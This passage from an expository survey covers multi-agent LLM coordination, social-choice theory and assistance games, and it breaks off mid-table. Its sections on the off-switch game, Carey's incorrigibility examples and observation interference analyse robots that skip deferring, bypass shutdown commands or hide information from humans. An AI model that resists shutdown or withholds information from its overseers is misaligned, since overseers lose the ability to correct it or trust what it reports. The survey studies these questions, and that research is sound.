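Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, looked for the point at which groups fail. In one of their tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. One agent also knows that the water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill.

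Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. The researchers then varied the conditions for groups of GPT-4.1, an older model, on three of the tasks:

| Condition | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 0.8% |
| After an ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Agents told that others may have different facts | 36.7% |
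| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents told to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every agent made to disclose all its facts first | 96.7% |
| Single agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

The jump to 96.7 percent is strong evidence that these groups could use the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion did not help (those groups scored only 10 percent), so forgetting does not explain the failure either. The study used only three tasks and one model, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between discussion and full disclosure.

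Agents in a Dec-POMDP have less room for this mistake because the observation function is common knowledge, so each agent can work out what its teammates may have missed. Li and colleagues' agents did not normally know whether their facts differed from anyone else's. But telling them that their facts differed closed only part of the gap, and they were still wrong more than half the time even when directly instructed to share everything.

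Agreement can also come too quickly. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of people with groups of language models on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. When only one member had picked a card at the start, human groups almost always brought it up early, but groups of language models often never mentioned it, apparently because they had already settled on an answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven.

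### Honest reports that leave out what matters

An agent can honestly report its conclusion and still leave out the facts its teammate needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent's honest estimate of the chance that they match is 50 percent, whatever it has seen. The agents can settle the question by exchanging the connector types. Exchanging their estimates doesn't help, because the estimates are, in Blackwell's terms, so garbled that they contain no information about the answer.

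In a test with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications themselves gave it in all 60. For both Qwen models tested, the individual probabilities were exactly correct, so the errors came from what the reports left out. Probabilities are enough when each agent has an independent reading of the same thing. When three agents each had a noisy sensor on one machine, Chu and Shen could recover the best joint estimate from the agents' reports alone.

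Sometimes an agent cannot know which fact matters until someone asks. In another test, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). The pair found the right entry in all 100 cases when the first agent sent the code before the second replied, but in 74 when the second had to send entries without knowing the code. Compressing the manual removed this disadvantage.

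Agents may fail to use information even when they receive all of it. With a manual of 1,024 compressed entries, the final reader received everything but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until the researchers allowed it more reasoning. *SILO-BENCH* (2026) found a similar problem in larger groups, where agents exchanged many messages but failed to combine what they learned. On its hardest tasks, no group of more than 50 agents succeeded.

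### A scout that lies

Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which an agent receives plenty of reports but should not believe all of them. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful listener could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others.

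The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that accepts every report as true, and with another that ignores the liar once its reports contradict those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the liar lied more often, Anthropic's Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

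The lying scout followed a script and had no payoff of its own, so this tested error detection, not strategic communication. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias and can allow for it, whereas the listener here had to discover that a scout was unreliable. An agent that assumes its sources share its objective and report accurately has no reason to check for this, and will act much like the rule that trusts everyone.

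Making agents generally more trusting would help them accept a decisive fact from a single teammate, but would also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic therefore argues that no single adjustment to an agent's level of trust can solve both problems. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can learn to judge when to believe a report.

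## Building one team objective out of different goals

Pushing a crate from the left might be worth 8 to Robot 1 and 2 to Robot 2, while pushing it from the right is worth 3 to Robot 1 and 6 to Robot 2. A planner then has no single number to maximise. The robots' owners could try to supply one by agreeing on a group objective that takes both payoffs into account. If both robots acted on it, they would be a team again. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, such an objective must be a weighted sum of the individual payoffs.

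### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with the same probabilities.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

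It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b.

The conditions so far allow negative weights. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the weights can all be positive if the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and no member opposes.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum for two members without advanced mathematics. Suppose each member's utility runs from 0 to 1. Let W(x, y) be the group's utility for an outcome worth x to the first member and y to the second, with W(0, 0) = 0.

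1. Compare an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y). The first member expects x/2 from either lottery and the second expects y/2, so both are indifferent.
2. The group must therefore be indifferent too. Since it ranks lotteries by expected utility, W(x, y)/2 = W(x, 0)/2 + W(0, y)/2, and so W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).
3. Now compare (x, 0) for certain with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability x and (0, 0) otherwise. Both members are again indifferent, so W(x, 0) = x × W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, y) = y × W(0, 1).
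4. If w₁ stands for W(1, 0) and w₂ for W(0, 1), then W(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y.

Step 1 assumes that the outcomes (x, 0) and (0, y) are possible. Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call that proof faulty and give another. The theorem holds without the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

The premises exclude some rules that seem fair, such as choosing the plan with the highest payoff for the worst-off member. Suppose a coin toss decides between payoffs of (10, 0) and (0, 10). If we apply the rule to final outcomes, the toss is worth 0 and a certain (5, 5) is worth 5, which violates the third premise because both members are indifferent between the two. If we apply it to expected payoffs, the toss is worth 5, although each of its possible outcomes is worth 0. This violates the second premise, because an expected utility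 is an average and can't be higher than every value being averaged.

Many people would nevertheless rather toss a coin to decide which of two equally sick patients gets a single dose of medicine than just pick one. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise on such grounds in 1967. Anyone who thinks a fair procedure has value in itself can reject that premise and the weighted sum that depends on it.

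### What the weights leave open

The theorem does not determine the weights. The effect of equal weights depends on the units of the payoffs, so they are not necessarily neutral. Adding the robots' payoffs favours the left, but if Robot 2's owner had written the same preferences on a scale ten times as large, the sums would be 28 for the left and 63 for the right.

Relative utilitarianism removes the units by rescaling each member's utility so that its worst option is 0 and its best is 1, and then adding the results. Karni and Weymark build a justification for this rule on Harsanyi's theorem. If leaving the crate alone is worth 0 to both robots, the left scores 8/8 + 2/6, or about 1.33, and the right now wins with 3/8 + 6/6, or about 1.38. But suppose the robots could also push from the back, which would be worth 0 to Robot 1 and 12 to Robot 2. The scores become 1.17 for the left, 0.88 for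 the right and 1 for the back, so adding an option that the planner does not choose has changed the winner from right to left.

When the members are people, it is also unclear what the sum measures. Expected utilities describe choices between gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that they need not measure how well off anyone is. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, Harsanyi's sum is higher when two people have 5 units of well-being each than when one has 10 and the other none, even though total well-being is the same.

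Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. Even if that is right, it settles only how to measure one person's gains. Someone still has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's.

### Compromises that no weights select

A plan is Pareto efficient if no other available plan gives some member more without giving another less. A plan that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is efficient, since a plan that is better for one member and worse for none has a higher sum. But some efficient plans do not maximise any weighted sum.

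Suppose two towns share a reservoir, and the only possible plans are worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to them. The compromise, (4, 4), is efficient because each alternative makes one town worse off. If the first town has weight w and the second 1 − w, the three plans score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At least one of the other two plans always scores 5 or more, so a planner that maximises a weighted sum never chooses the compromise.

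This happens because the set of achievable payoffs is not convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and here the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), which no plan achieves. If the towns can toss a coin to choose between the outer plans, each expects 5, and (4, 4) is no longer efficient. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, assume that a planner can always randomise between whole plans. Under that assumption, every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum.

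A town might object that it cannot risk getting no water. A decision theorist would answer that the town's utilities should already reflect this, in which case the compromise would be worth more than 4 to it. This answer is less useful if the law forbids the towns to gamble with their water supply, or if nobody has measured their attitudes to risk. Even when the coin toss is available, it is not the only best choice under equal weights, because it scores 5 and so does giving all the water to either town.

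### When a member would do better alone

An efficient plan can also leave a member worse off than with no agreement at all. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives an example in which Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money:

| Owner | Item | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Book | 2 | 4 |
| Bill | Whip | 2 | 2 |
| Bill | Ball | 2 | 1 |
| Bill | Bat | 2 | 2 |
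| Bill | Box | 4 | 1 |
| Jack | Pen | 10 | 1 |
| Jack | Toy | 4 | 1 |
| Jack | Knife | 6 | 2 |
| Jack | Hat | 2 | 2 |

The highest possible total gain is 18, and several swaps achieve it. In one, Bill gives up only the book and takes everything Jack has, so Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. This swap is efficient, but Jack would refuse it. A participation constraint requires that each party do at least as well as it would without an agreement.

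Nash asked which deal two equally skilled bargainers would reach if each knew the other's preferences. He required that no other deal be better for both, that bargainers in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options they would not have chosen leave the deal unchanged. He also required that the deal not depend on the units of either person's utility. He proved that the only rule meeting these requirements is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains in utility over having no deal.

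| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Everything | 20 | −2 | 18 | −40 |
| Book, whip, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Book, whip, bat, ball | Pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |

The last of these swaps is Nash's solution. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would double every product, so the same swap would still have the largest product.

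A planner would choose the same swap by maximising Bill's gain plus 2.4 times Jack's. Bargaining can therefore supply the weights that Harsanyi's theorem does not specify, but only for the particular problem being bargained over. If Bill and Jack had other goods to trade, the ratio would probably differ, so a pair that bargains afresh each time does not behave like one agent with a fixed objective.

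Nash's solution also gives a party more if it has a good alternative to agreement. If the crate robots can randomise between left and right, and neither has other work, the solution gives Robot 1 an expected payoff of 5.25 and Robot 2 one of 4.2. If Robot 2 could earn 2.8 elsewhere, the payoffs would become 3.5 and 5.6. The solution is a reasonable prediction of what two firms would agree, but less convincing as a standard of fairness. Other requirements than Nash's are also plausible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, start from different axioms and reach a different unique solution.

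### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's second premise presupposes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. If members differ in both utilities and probabilities, the theorem becomes an impossibility result. Mongin and Pivato show that a group cannot then both respect its members' unanimous preferences and maximise an expected utility of its own, except in the unusual case where there is no pair of options that all members rank the same way.

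Critch and Russell ask for less. They consider a machine that acts for several principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it makes decisions, and require only that its policy be efficient when each principal judges it by their own beliefs. With two principals, such a policy chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the principals gave to what the machine has since observed, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities they now expect from the action. The principal who predicted the observations better gains influence.

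Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling to sum to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. If it stays dry, Alice's weight becomes 0.1 and Bob's becomes 0.9.

The proof turns the problem into a kind of single-agent problem. Because the machine can randomise between policies, an efficient policy must maximise a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, at the outset. The machine can therefore plan as if a hidden coin flip had picked one principal, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. Its observations are evidence about which principal was picked, so it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. When the principals have the same beliefs, the observations provide no such evidence, so the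 weights stay fixed and the objective is the same as in Harsanyi's formula.

The shifting weights matter if the machine has to divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the machine instead gives Alice the whole cake when it rains and Bob the whole cake when it is dry, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each gives a probability of 0.9 to the weather that wins them the cake. (Critch and Russell let the decision depend on the colour of the cake, but rain works the same way.) Both prefer this policy to splitting, and Critch and Russell prove that no policy with fixed weights can match it for both. If their forecasts of rain had been 0.6 and 0.4, each would have expected only 18 from this policy, and the machine would have split the cake whatever the weather.

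The main argument that the bet is fair is that both principals agree to it, but they agree only because each expects to win. By any single forecast, the bet lowers their total expected utility from 40 to 30. It is better for Alice than half a cake only if the true chance of rain is above 2/3, and better for Bob only if it is below 1/3. If the chance is 1/2, each has an expected utility of 15. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people may have the last word on their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference.

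The loss of influence can also be severe. If Alice and Bob made the same forecasts two days running and it rained both days, Bob's weight would fall to about 0.01. The machine would then largely ignore Bob in every later decision, including those unrelated to the weather.

Bob would probably not consent again after losing. Once it has rained, he gets nothing under the agreement but would get 20 from an even split. If he can insist on half then, Alice has no reason to accept the bet. A team with a common reward does not have this problem. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result helps only if the principals remain willing to honour the contract after its implicit bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Many real disagreements would shrink once each side learned what the other thinks, which would reduce the gains from betting.

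### Principals who exaggerate

A planner also needs accurate information about what the principals want. If it adds up the payoffs that the crate robots' owners report, Robot 2's owner can claim that pushing from the right is worth 8 instead of 6. Pushing from the right then has the higher total, 11 to 10, and Robot 2 gets 6 instead of 2.

In an assistance game, a robot acts for one person and shares that person's payoff, but does not know at first what it is. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and people may gain by misleading the robot.

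Fickinger and colleagues study robots that learn from demonstrations. A common method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of what people show it. Suppose one person wants a room at 18 degrees and demonstrates that, while another wants 21. If the second person demonstrates 21, the robot sets the room to 19.5 degrees, but if they demonstrate 24, it sets the room to exactly 21. The first person could then demonstrate 12 to bring it back to 18, and so on. The researchers show that a person can quickly calculate the best misleading demonstration even in more complex tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

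An earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), tested this in a small simulated grid with two people. One person's best demonstration was honest when the two had similar preferences, but misleading when their preferences were quite different.

No rule for combining demonstrations can remove the problem entirely. A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 implies that if everyone always has a best strategy that does not depend on what others do, the rule must allow only two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Groves's scheme avoids this result because the managers' pay can depend on their reports, but Fickinger and colleagues' robot cannot pay anyone.

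Their remedy is to make demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Someone who has to sit in the room at 24 degrees while demonstrating has less reason to exaggerate. Suppose payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, and each person gives the demonstration β times as much weight as the robot's later behaviour. A misleading demonstration then lowers that person's total payoff by at least β, while its effect on the robot can raise it by at most M. If β is greater than M, honesty is best under any rule.

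Smaller values of β also help. When three people vote on three options, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically if β is 0, but only a ninth do if β is 1. In a grid experiment, however, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. That threshold is hard to meet for a robot that learns for a day and then serves people for years, because its later behaviour would matter much more to them than the demonstration.

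Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, a robot can fail to learn which option is best for the group. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people for an option only the first time they choose it. Impatient people then choose the options in order from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. A ranking does not show how strongly they prefer one option to another, so the robot may still miss the highest total. In the worst case, the ratio of the best total to the robot's total grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

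### How learning systems get their weights

Researchers who train cooperative agents on several objectives usually take as given how much weight the team places on each one. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026), someone outside the system sets these weights, and the team's score is the weighted sum of its scores on the objectives. Each agent also has its own weights, which affect only how it learns. The training method estimates how changing an agent's weights would alter the team's later score, and adjusts them to raise that score. In simulated tasks, the resulting policies traded off the objectives better than those from the comparison methods.

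Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why teammates might need different weights for their goals. If two self-driving cars at a crossing both put speed first, they may collide, and if both put safety first, they may both wait. They do better if one gives more weight to speed and the other to safety. In the researchers' method, each agent has a planner that chooses the agent's weights based on what the agent observes. They train the planners on the team's reward, plus a bonus for choosing weights that differ from other agents' weights.

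Wang and colleagues prove that such diversity raises the team's reward when learning steps are small, but they assume that each agent's weights differ from the average in a direction that helps the team. The proof depends heavily on this assumption, because agents could also specialise in the wrong objectives. The paper's experiments, which include a traffic-control task, suggest that the planners often find useful differences.

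The agents' separate weights are only a means of raising a team score that somebody has already chosen, as are the blends of individual and team rewards that designers use during training. The agents cannot bargain over that score or refuse to take part. If the two cars belonged to different companies, the companies would still have to agree on how to weigh a minute saved by one car against a minute lost by the other.

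## When only some teammates know the shared objective

Even after a team's objective is settled, some members may not know what it is. A kitchen assistant may want dinner to turn out exactly as the cook wants it without knowing what the cook has planned. The two have a common reward, but only the cook can evaluate it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this situation as an assistance game with one human and one robot, which Fickinger and colleagues later extended to several people. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program only watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing, while in the cooperative version the robot also acts. The game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

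- S, T and γ are the states, the transition function and the discount factor, as in the earlier models.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- Θ is the set of possible values of a parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants.
- R gives one reward, for both players, for each state, joint action and value of θ.
- P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.

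The human sees θ at the start and the robot does not, but both know P₀ and see the state and each other's actions. The robot should learn to serve the human's tastes rather than copy them. For example, if it sees someone drink coffee every morning, it should learn to make them coffee.

### One planner for both players

An assistance game is an unusually simple Dec-POMDP because θ is the only private information and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the virtual coordinator to turn the game into a single-agent problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For example, 100 states and 10 values of θ give 1,000 hidden states. They also showed that some optimal joint policy uses nothing from the past except the robot's current belief about θ. In Dec-Tiger, by contrast, each agent's private history grows with every sound it hears.

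The coordinator still has many options at each step, because a prescription for the human must name an action for every value of θ. With three actions and ten values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 prescriptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor without losing optimality. Because the human has full information, a planner can find the human's best action for one value of θ at a time.

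Even a game with a single exchange can be hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the players repeat one exchange many times. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may be new, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds. The researchers give polynomial-time algorithms that, over many rounds, achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward of the best fixed joint policy. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, so many particular games may be easier.

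Their method has the human change policy rarely and the assistant adapt quickly, so the assistant can keep up. But people do not run algorithms that researchers choose for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that programming both players to follow a joint policy is "clearly infeasible" in practice.

### The paperclip game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why the human should not act as if the robot were absent. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth t and a staple is worth 1 − t, where t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the human knows t. The human first makes 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

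The robot learns nothing more before it acts, so it should act as though t equalled the average value of t given what the human did. If that average is above 5/9, making 90 clips is best, since 90t is then more than 50. If it is below 4/9, making 90 staples is best. In between, making 50 of each is best.

Someone working alone would make 2 clips when t is above 0.5 and 2 staples when it is below. One of each is always worth 1, so it ties with the others only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour will respond to 2 clips by making 90 more, because t then averages 0.75. It will respond to 2 staples with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each. The human can predict these replies and compare the totals:

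| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clips | 90 clips | 92t |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) |

The first two totals are equal when 92t = 51, or t = 51/92 (about 0.554). The last two are equal when t = 41/92 (about 0.446). So the human does best to make one of each when t is between these values.

If t is 0.49, for example, 2 staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. The human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but this also teaches the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The robot's replies stay the same once it expects this. It now infers from 2 clips that t is above 0.554, with an average of about 0.78, and from one of each that t still averages 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

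Averaged over all values of t, the total is 69 if the human acts as if alone and 69.27 if the human teaches. If the robot knew t from the start, the total would be 69.28, so three possible signals are enough to convey almost everything the robot needs. But a reversed code, in which 2 staples mean "make clips", is also an equilibrium, with a total of about 68.3. The robot therefore can't work out how to interpret the human's actions just from knowing that they share a reward.

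The researchers found a similar benefit in a larger task, in which a human steers a robot around a grid to show it which areas are valuable. A person who only collects reward goes to the best spot and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the rest of the grid. Simulated humans taught the robot more by visiting several good areas. In tests with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot later lost less reward after these demonstrations.

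### Reading actions as lessons

A robot that does not expect to be taught can become impossible to correct. In an example from Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The human wants either shape A, which needs a block at the side next, or shape B, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

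Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. It then expects a human who wants A always to build at the side, and one who wants B to do so half the time. If its starting belief in A is p, seeing a block at the side raises that belief to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

This probability is below 1/2 whenever p is below 1/3. When p is 0.3, for example, it is 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the human builds on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the human wants B. A human who wants A therefore cannot get it.

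Lazarski and Fisac's robot goes one step further and infers that a block at the side must mean A, because a human who wanted B could have made that clear by building on top. The human can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. However, someone who wants B and builds at the side without thinking will get A. Earlier researchers had criticised such robots for depending too heavily on whether people really mean to teach. Lazarski and Fisac answer that their robot at least lets the human determine the outcome.

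### Why an uncertain robot has reason to defer

Under the same model, a robot can have a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to both players and switching off is worth 0, but only the human knows U.

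Suppose U is 4 with probability 3/4 and −4 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 3 − 1 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is 4, so waiting is worth 3 on average. The robot gains 1 by waiting because the human prevents the harmful outcomes. For any distribution of U, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least the larger of 0 and the average of U, and strictly more whenever U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative.

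The robot has a reason to let the human switch it off only if the human's decision depends on U and waiting for that decision has no downside. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to allow it.

The human may also make the wrong decision. If this happens with probability q, waiting is worth 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q, so it is better than acting only if q is below 1/4. If the robot were 95 percent sure that the action was good, q would have to be below 5 percent. The more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to defer, and if it is certain, it should defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Sometimes a robot should not defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

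### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot can only weigh the human's judgement against its own using the probabilities it has. If it is wrongly certain that the action is good, it will treat any attempt to stop it as human error. If it wrongly believes that a perfectly rational human errs 30 percent of the time, it will act at once and lose an average of 1.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that programming errors could remove the reason to defer in this way. In Carey's main example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it earns 2 or loses 50. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error in its reward function makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so nothing the human communicates about θ can change the robot's choice.

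Even if the human always gives the best advice, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If engineers make the robot obey the command automatically, the human can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting down any robot that does something else. But a faulty robot will bypass the point where the human gives the command if it can find a way.

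Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, a correctly working robot also shuts down. If the reward only offsets what the robot expects to lose, a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

The theorem assumes that the robot's prior and reward function are correct, so Carey's examples do not contradict it. A defender could answer that the designers should make the robot uncertain about those too. Carey replies that reasoning about every possible world and value function is intractable, so designers will use approximations that may contain errors. I find this persuasive for off switches, since people mainly need them when something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately.

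*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach but replaces the single learned reward with a small set of separate safety values. It proves that an agent with these values accepts correction in a one-round off-switch game, even when the human and the agent see different things. It also bounds the probability of a violation over longer periods if the agent learns the values accurately and plans nearly optimally.

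### When the human is missing information too

In practice, an assistant often knows things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an assistant with a correct model and a rational human may then do better by not always deferring. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether its code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

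| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2, where running it is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. The team does better if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only with new code, which the human again allows only on version 2. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If either could tell the other what it knew, they would run the code only when it helped and average 2.

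Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to the human if the human has all of the assistant's relevant information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of the human's. When each has relevant information the other lacks, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less.

A helpful assistant may even hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a human choosing a version of some software from a list. The assistant knows which versions will work on the human's computer but can communicate only by removing items from the list. If five versions are available and two will work, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40 percent of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the three that won't work.

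Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal joint policy avoids such interference if the assistant has no private information or can send the human unlimited messages. They also point out that a human who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions work, so they distinguish an action that hides information from a whole policy that does. Optimal play by both sides never requires a policy that leaves the human less informed than an otherwise equivalent one.

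That result does not cover humans who make mistakes. In another example, one of two command options is better than the other by either 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact difference, while a summary identifies only the better option, so its reader expects a difference of 4. If people make more mistakes when the difference seems small, they can get an average reward of about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

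An assistant that hides information also risks hiding something useful. In a simulation with five products, where the human and the assistant knew different facts about their quality, the assistant had more reason to hide products when it knew more or the human chose more randomly. When it had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward.

### Assistants that work out the goal

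Researchers had tested assistance games mostly on tiny problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger one, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human builds a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players receive 1 for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one, whoever makes it.

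When trained with a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each place, what the human will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward will follow. A search procedure then uses these estimates to compare possible sequences of actions.

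Training also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined a model that imitated them with one that planned ahead. They compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper:

| Assistant | Human actions | House completed | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
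| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

These results come from the simulated human. Real participants also needed fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed one wrong block, it often removed similar ones.

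In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build one structure from coloured pieces. Each sees only a flat picture of how the structure should look from their own side. They succeed only if it matches both pictures, so each has to infer what the other's picture shows. A language model controls the robot. For each picture the person might have, the model predicts what the person would do, compares this with what they did, and updates its beliefs about which picture they have.

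Five graduate students each worked with this robot, with a version that did not estimate their goal, and with a policy that had learned by playing with another learning agent:

| Robot | Average steps | Trust score afterwards |
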